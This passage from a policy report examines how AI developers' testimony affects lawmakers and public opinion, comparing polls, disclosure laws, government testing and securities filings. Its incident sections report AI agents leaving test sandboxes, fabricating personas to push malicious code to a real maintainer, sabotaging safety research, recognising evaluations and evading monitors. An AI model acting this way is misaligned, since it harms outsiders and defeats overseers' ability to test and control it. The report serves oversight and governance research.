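The order of the hearings weakens Leach's argument that industry shaped what senators thought. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", then Senator Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September. She also cites a remark by Senator Chris Coons as an example of senators taking up AI nationalism after industry representatives laid it out. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while two of the industry statements she quotes on this theme came from witnesses who testified only at later hearings.

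Booker and Coons could have picked up these ideas from other witnesses, private meetings or the news. They could also have held them for years, since American politicians worried about competition with China long before ChatGPT. Similar language shows that the senators and witnesses shared some assumptions, but not who got them from whom.

The hearings were also less dominated by industry than Leach suggests. She writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and she does not explain the difference. The appendix lists eight of the 21 only as industry representatives, and three of those eight ran companies and testified about election deepfakes. The total reaches ten only if it includes Marcus and Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry, and both men came to warn about the technology. Adding the three witnesses from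 the insiders' hearing whom she links to the industry would bring it to 13, but they came to describe what was wrong inside the companies.

Leach appears to have labeled the passages alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same themes. She does not report how often each theme came up, and she did not measure what senators believed before or after a hearing. She is also skeptical of AI's abilities, writing that AI models copy rather than learn and treating many forecasts of their benefits as hype. Later developments have weakened the case for that view. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems have since shown they can win the International Mathematical Olympiad and have made new contributions to theoretical physics. Some of what Leach calls a misunderstanding may have been a reasonable expectation.

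### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can measure beliefs directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports how elected officials answered the same questions in spring 2022 and in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

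| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who answered | 524 | 504 |
| Want the government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who want this | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are large changes for one year, especially among Republicans. Altman testified on May 16, 2023, so some officials may have heard about his call for licensing before they answered the second survey. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and many of the officials had probably tried it or read about it. GPT-4 followed in March, and in May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction. These events could have pushed opinion in the same direction as the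 testimony, and two surveys a year apart are not enough to separate the effects. The surveys also reached different people, so nobody can tell which officials changed their minds.

The questions make it hard to link the change to catastrophic risk in particular. Hatz and colleagues asked about surveillance, jobs, mental health, misinformation and the chance of war between great powers, among other things, but not about extinction or loss of human control. An official who wanted regulation in 2023 could have been thinking only about privacy.

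Officials' overall view of AI became much gloomier, but their expectations about these specific effects did not change significantly in the main analysis, which counted "I don't know" answers as neutral. When the researchers instead estimated what the people who gave those answers would have said, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy, democracy and misinformation.

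More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so a persuasive witness might have influenced them a lot. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI. It also covered local officials, and it concerned uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. They caution that their results may not apply to state or federal politicians, who are most likely to hear a developer testify.

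### When public opinion changed

Polls that repeat the same question are best for detecting change. According to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the biggest jump in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and the first Senate hearings took place. Concern then barely changed for three years, despite many more warnings from developers.

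Two other polls recorded a later rise in negative views of AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). A poll by Bentley University and Gallup showed a similar change (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

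| Question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley and Gallup) | 31% in 2025, nearly 40% in 2026 |

The Quinnipiac polls are the most informative about the warnings of 2026. Between March and September, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several AI researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Yet the share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI went from 55 to 53 percent. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, the two results rule out a rise of more than about three points.

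But people who answer a question about daily life may not be thinking about extinction. The increase in the year before March probably had more to do with work. Birnbaum reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points over the same period, to 70 percent. Amodei had warned that year of an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market, so developers may have contributed to this fear too.

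### Fear of catastrophe

Most American voters already believed AI could cause a catastrophe before Amodei testified about biological weapons on July 25, 2023, so his hearing cannot explain that belief. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports on a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that ended four days earlier, conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution. In that poll, 86 percent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and about three in four thought it could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

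In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording differs from YouGov's, and one poll covered voters while the other covered all adults. Still, the results are close enough to suggest that the public was open to the idea of such a threat early on. The developers' later testimony may have made the subject more prominent without persuading many more people that the danger was possible.

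A Politico poll began on September 13, 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon's posts. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of respondents said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) placed the results "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". The timing makes it plausible that the warnings affected opinion, but measuring the effect would require a poll from early September with the same question.

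The public does not seem to have adopted the experts' ranking of dangers either. Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52 percent told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order of concerns in a poll taken that month.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters on 18 possible harms, from bias to extinction. According to a summary by Hatz and colleagues, the public rated such risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. If voters had simply been repeating what experts told them, the two groups' estimates would probably have been closer.

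### Worry without trust

Americans who fear AI mostly do not trust the people who have warned them about it. In the September poll, only 24 percent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Distrust was just as common in 2023, when 82 percent of voters in the YouGov poll did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

Executives who have been frank about the danger do not seem to have escaped public distrust. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which more than two-thirds did not trust Altman or Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly. More than two-thirds also did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has been much less inclined to warn of disaster.

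People can believe a warning from someone they distrust. They may reason, as a court would, that an executive has little to gain by calling his own product deadly, and still distrust him for building something he says could kill them. Or they may have formed their views without listening to him at all. Separate poll questions about danger and trust cannot show which explanation applies. Pollsters could learn more by asking worried people where they first heard about the risk and whose opinion they rely on.

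In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people in a 2023 national survey who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to restrict them, while those who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation. This correlation does not prove that winning trust would reduce support for rules. But it raises the possibility that candid warnings in testimony have two opposite effects, making people more worried about the danger while also making the company look responsible enough to manage it alone.

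The public has so far shown little sign of the second effect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which noted that even leaders of the frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. The public agreed with these executives about the pace of AI but wanted someone else to set the rules.

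### How a hearing becomes a headline

Most people learn about a three-hour hearing from a headline or a short clip. Reporters look for something new and easy to quote, so they favor a vivid danger or a date over the conditions attached to it. Reuters, for example, led with biological attacks after the July 2023 hearing. After the 2025 hearing, Altman's "disastrous" remark got more attention than his support for outside testing, though his support for testing would have been more useful for understanding what OpenAI wanted.

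These examples do not show how often coverage distorts testimony. To find out, researchers could list every claim about risk in a transcript, with its date, probability and conditions, and check which parts appeared in the next day's reports.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2019 argument that experts' public statements can raise awareness of existential risks, and this awareness may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents. The paper also notes that most people worried more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. The press has since had an incident to report, the attack on Hugging Face, so experts' statements are no longer the only basis for concern.

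Hollywood had shown the public dangerous AI before either of them did. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporter for the October poll story that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the larger danger, he mentioned *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that".

### What one talk changed

A public talk at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some evidence of how an hour of argument can affect an audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why it could cause extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. This format resembled a hearing more than an opinion poll does.

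Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

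| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

If lawmakers react in the same way, testimony will most influence members who are new to the subject. By the third or fourth hearing, a witness who makes a familiar argument may change few minds. But this pattern is uncertain because the groups were small, and the result for experts rests on two people who lowered their estimates.

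The audience members had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate before anyone spoke was about 50 percent, compared with 16 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number afterward. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who surveyed the audience. He is not a developer, so the event cannot show whether people find the same warning more convincing from someone building the technology.

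### A study that could isolate the effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of developers' testimony on anyone's beliefs. It is also hard to find an experiment that varies only who delivers a warning about AI catastrophe.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 would make such an experiment easy, because the chief executives of three developers and critics such as Hinton and Bengio all signed it, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same words to any of them. Suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 people to four equal groups. One group reads the sentence with the executives' names, one reads it with the professors' names, one reads it with no names, and one reads about something else. The researchers would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points between two groups.

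If the executives' version raised concern more than the professors' did, it would suggest that people find the executives more credible because they are speaking against their own interests. If it raised concern less, it would probably mean that people suspect advertising or a bid for favorable rules. The researchers should question everyone again a month later, since a reaction that fades in a week is unlikely to affect a law.

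The same approach could work with officials. In their two surveys, Hatz and colleagues reminded a random group of officials that some children born today might still be alive in 2100. The reminder made no statistically significant difference to the officials' view of AI's long-term effects. Replacing the reminder with a warning from a named speaker would be a small change to the survey.

Reading one sentence is much less than sitting through a hearing, so a second experiment would need real testimony. Researchers could have a developer brief congressional staff in two rounds, choose at random which offices go first, and survey both groups between the rounds. Some staff would refuse to answer. Some would also talk to colleagues in other offices, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

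The survey should ask people what the developer said as well as how worried they are. Someone who forgets the conditions attached to a forecast may become more worried because of a claim the developer did not make.

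## Testimony compared with tests, disclosure laws and expert reports

Lawmakers can also learn about catastrophic risk outside hearings. Developers publish safety documents about their models and, if they sell shares, describe their risks to investors. California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure. Government institutes and outside evaluators test models, and scientists and legislative staff summarize the research.

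The table roughly rates these sources on five criteria: how much they draw on facts from inside the companies, how independent they are of developers, how easily others can check them, how soon they appear, and how easily a non-specialist can follow them. The most independent sources tend to have the least access to inside information.

| Source | Access to the facts | Independence | Checkability | Speed | Clarity |
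|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' testimony | High, if the witness knows them | Low | Good for past events, poor for forecasts | Days to weeks | High |
| System cards and risk reports | High | Low | Medium | Usually at release | Low |
| Disclosure required by law | High | Low, since companies write it | Medium, with fines for falsehoods | Hours to months | Varies |
| Government testing | Medium, with developers' consent | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Medium |
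| Outside evaluators | Depends on the contract | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Medium |
| International AI Safety Report | Low | Fairly high | High | About once a year | High |
| Legislative research services | Low | High | High | Days to years | High |
| Securities filings | High | Low | Medium, since investors can sue | Quarterly or yearly | Low |

### System cards and risk reports

Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model, and the results, in a system card. They go further in a risk report, arguing how likely their models are to cause particular kinds of harm. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on April 7, the day it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. It described how its models might do harm, then weighed evidence such as how people used them and how earlier models had behaved.

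These documents can contain admissions that an executive is unlikely to volunteer at a hearing. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" to date, meaning its behavior best matched what Anthropic intended. Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Both statements can be true because people give a more capable model more dangerous work. A witness with five minutes to answer could truthfully mention only the first statement.

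Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's most worrying behavior appeared only after staff had started using it internally, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in that time. This admission is much more useful than a promise to test thoroughly for a lawmaker deciding whether tests before release are enough.

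Written reports also make corrections easier to find. Three days after publishing its April report, Anthropic changed it to make clear that its testers had attacked one key part of its monitoring system, not the whole system. People who hear an overstatement in testimony may never learn that the company later withdrew it.

But the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. The system card for Mythos Preview is also 244 pages long, so most lawmakers would have to rely on staff or journalists to find the important parts.

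### Disclosure required by law

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state receives incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and serious incidents | The public and the state | Signed in December 2025 to take effect in January 2027; the governor announced registration from November 2026 |
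| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and serious incidents | Mainly regulators | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 puts its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

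California's law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. Large developers can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as testimony, so it is much broader than the federal law on false statements to Congress. The California law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

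As the legislature passed it, California's SB 53 counted loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but it is unclear whether that would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. A member of Congress would learn little from those summaries about any one company.

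The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that the Act relies on notices to users and technical documents for regulators. It does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

Compulsory disclosure can change companies' behavior as well as inform lawmakers. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies required to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. Disclosure may be harder for AI because catastrophic risk, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement. Until developers report on the same tests in the same form, lawmakers will struggle to compare companies.

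### Government testing institutes

AISI, Britain's testing institute, tests some frontier models before release and publishes many of its findings. In late 2024, when both institutes had other names, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Government tests are most useful when they check a claim that could be advertising. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws, a reason that also made the model sound impressive. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI independently judged the model a step up from earlier frontier models. Lawmakers could then believe that part of the warning without trusting Anthropic.

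AISI has also produced evidence on the race with China, which dominated Altman's 2025 hearing. In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment with CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. A senator who fears that regulation will end America's lead can use such measurements to estimate how much delay would erase it.

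AISI itself describes limits to the tests. In one set, Mythos Preview continued to sabotage AI safety research at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 did not appear to do the same, but AISI could not rule out that models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested. Officials also admitted to MPs in October that AISI has no legal right to see a model.

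### Outside evaluators

METR and similar research organizations also need a developer's permission, and a contract determines what they can see. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack to one week of agents' activity. In September 2026, Anthropic gave METR broader terms to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

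Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and announced three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR's review, Anthropic discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

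If an Anthropic executive had testified in early August that three incidents had occurred, the executive would have been sincere but wrong. No oath or cross-examination would have exposed the mistake, because nobody at the company knew about it. The prospect of an outside check gave Anthropic a reason to go back through its records.

### The Mythos 5 test, as told by AISI and Anthropic

In late July 2026, an agent that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model developed by Anthropic. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, so lawmakers can compare a government tester's account of the event with the developer's.

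The agents in the test had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. One agent running Mythos 5 left the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a public project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

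AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4, a week after it discovered the problem. The report covered the institute's own mistakes as well as the model's behavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. AISI also had no system watching the test as it ran, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

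AISI and Anthropic reported different rates of unsanctioned actions because they counted different sets of models. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted only the company's own model, Mythos 5, which took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. Both figures are correct, but Anthropic's is more useful for judging Mythos 5, even though it reflects worse on the company.

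Both organizations published longer analyses on October 23. AISI's researchers wanted to know whether the agent had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the agent's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a safe simulation and separately asked it whether attacking would be harmful.

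After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified itself with bad arguments, for example that a file written for AI coding assistants meant the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments supported carrying on, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning.

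They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six did so in 8 percent or fewer. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs, its reasoning included statements that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Anthropic's investigation reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the company replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, the model started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic wrote that the underlying failures reflected wider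 problems with how the model behaves during evaluations, not just in cybersecurity tests.

The accounts differ most on whether the problem is under control. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues pointed to an earlier incident at Anthropic, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The claims concern different incidents, so they do not contradict each other, but a lawmaker who heard only Anthropic's would have too much confidence in monitoring.

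They also disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are more likely to realize they are in a safety test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that later Anthropic models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs, so they could not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic sells the newer models, so it has a commercial interest in the more reassuring explanation.

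AISI could not determine the cause because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models. It suspects that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but calls its evidence indirect. Anthropic could test this idea with its training records.

The two accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked, and Kumari's article describes the result as a joint review. AISI was also investigating a test it had set up badly. AISI has given METR access to the transcripts for a separate review, which should help with both problems.

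AISI's work corrected an impression left by Anthropic's documents. In Mythos 5's system card, which predates AISI's July test, Anthropic wrote that the model's results on behavioral tests were roughly comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before finishing, so the true gap may be smaller, and AISI measured only one kind of misconduct. Still, lawmakers who relied on the system card would not have expected such a large difference.

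### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe its business and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the description misstates or omits a fact that would matter to them. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out before Anthropic's filing that the company's officers and directors would have to sign the document, whereas the company had previously been able to discuss extinction with few consequences.

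Anthropic's IPO filing of October 26, 2026 has 335 pages, and 93 of them cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had spent 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing on risks.

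Liability makes companies more careful in these statements, but it also gives them a reason to list even unlikely risks, because leaving out a risk that later materializes can be very expensive and listing one costs almost nothing. A company would therefore mention catastrophe whether it thought the chance was 20 percent or one in a million. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. So the warning about humanity is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

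The list is long, but Anthropic may still not have described the danger fully. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Securities law protects investors, so it gives a company no reason to dwell on harm to people who own no shares.

The specific admissions are more informative. In a draft that Reuters saw before the public filing, Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of its evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. AISI met the same difficulty with Anthropic's newer models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned investors it cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it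 will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

Most large companies disclose far less. Saeri and colleagues examined annual reports, websites and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They estimate that 16.1 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge the risk of AI being used for weapons or cyberattacks, with a plausible range of 10.3 to 21.9 percent. In the top 100, 35 companies acknowledged this risk, as did 14 in the random sample, where each company represents nine in the estimate.

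That figure provides little information about catastrophic risk, because it would include a retailer worried about better malware, and most of the companies only use AI. The 13 companies among the top 100 that develop general-purpose models are more comparable to the developers who testify. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the top 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, a risk that experts had ranked among the most severe.

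The study has two important gaps. It covers only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing, and the researchers collected most of the documents in early 2026, before the summer's incidents. But it shows what companies tend to leave out when no rule specifies which AI risks they must address. Saeri and colleagues recommend a standard set of risks for every company to report on, plus others that depend on its industry and role in AI.

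### Expert reports and legislative research services

Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei in 2023, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in Britain that year. AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition.

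The report covers what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks, and where they disagree. A lawmaker who has heard three alarmed witnesses, or three calm ones, can use it to check whether their view is common among experts. But it relies mostly on published research, so it cannot make up for results that developers keep private. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out five months before agents attacked Hugging Face and Mythos 5 targeted a real project.

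Legislatures also employ their own researchers. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy options, and the Government Accountability Office has a team that assesses new technology. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for MPs and peers. These staff have no models to sell and are used to writing for non-specialists, but they do not test frontier models and have no special access to developers' records.

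Congress once had more help from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and put under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The office had about 140 staff when it closed in 1995. Its analysts could spend a year or more examining a claim that powerful people wanted Congress to believe. In 1988 they concluded that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defense system might well fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war.

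A new office could do the same for claims about AI, but it would have to work faster. A two-year study begun when ChatGPT came out would have appeared in late 2024 and missed the agents that worry lawmakers now. The office would also need a legal right to see developers' test results, or its analysts could only summarize public documents. Even without that right, it could help committees between hearings by comparing system cards, checking whether developers had kept earlier promises and drafting questions for witnesses.

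### What only a witness can do

A developer decides what to put in a system card, and readers have no way to ask follow-up questions in the document. At a hearing, a named person has to answer in public, and committee members can press for what the first answer left out. In 2023, Altman admitted that the industry could do great harm, but only after Marcus pointed out that he had avoided the subject. OpenAI's witness in London disclosed that the company had canceled a release, which gave MPs something to investigate.

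These exchanges are more productive when members have read the other sources first. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, testified in New York two months after AISI's first report on Mythos 5. Council members could have asked whether his team had tested the model on long tasks with a real internet connection and, if so, how the model behaved. That would have used his expertise much better than asking him to quantify the worst catastrophe.

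A senator could also use Anthropic's filing to ask which models the company released based on tests that the models had recognized as tests, and who approved each release. Investors can sue over the filing's contents, but they cannot make anyone explain them immediately. If the witness does not know the answer, the committee can ask who does and call that person next.

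## Whether developers' testimony leads to regulatory capture

Lawmakers who rely on AI developers for facts may come to rely on them for policy too. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own safety protocols.

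Developers clearly influence AI policy, but it is harder to show that their influence has made policy worse. Their private conversations with politicians have probably mattered more than their testimony.

### How an industry can capture a rule

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that companies often want regulation because a government can keep out competitors, which companies cannot do themselves. A favorable rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few cents, so the companies have much more reason to lobby. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start up since it was created in 1938.

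Licensing AI models could work the same way. If, for illustration, a license cost $50 million for every applicant, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on the license, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 50%.

Later scholars pointed out that companies can also gain from weak rules. They may win an exemption, shift their duties onto the businesses that use their products, or persuade the government to let them regulate themselves. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, note that most people who discuss capture in AI mean only Stigler's version. Anyone who judges testimony by that version alone will miss that a witness who reassures lawmakers may be serving the company's interests as much as one who alarms them.

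Some forms of capture work by shaping what policymakers know. A company can steer their attention toward some problems and away from others, or withhold facts that would support stricter rules. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the industry knows far more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

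A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing on cryptocurrency. An exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and sent them to testify. They gave members "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A committee that ignored such witnesses would lose the helpful information too.

Cultural capture can occur without withheld facts or favors, when policymakers share the industry's assumptions, belong to the same social circles or look up to its leaders. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some elected officials echo executives because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Status also affects who counts as an expert. Some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it. Leach looked for such shared assumptions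 in the Senate's hearings but could not show that senators got them from the industry.

### When influence counts as capture

Wei and colleagues say capture has happened only if a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. A company that successfully lobbies for a good law has not captured anyone, and neither has a company that lobbies hard for a bad law and fails. Lawmakers who write a bad law without industry influence have made a mistake, but they have not been captured.

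People disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than about half. Someone who cares most about innovation could see a licensing law as capture, while someone who cares most about catastrophic risk could see the lack of one as capture.

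Causation is also hard to prove. Most lobbying happens in private, and a researcher has to work out what lawmakers would have done without it. A bill that resembles a company's proposal is only weak evidence of the company's influence, since the company may have proposed something lawmakers already wanted.

### What experts said in early 2024

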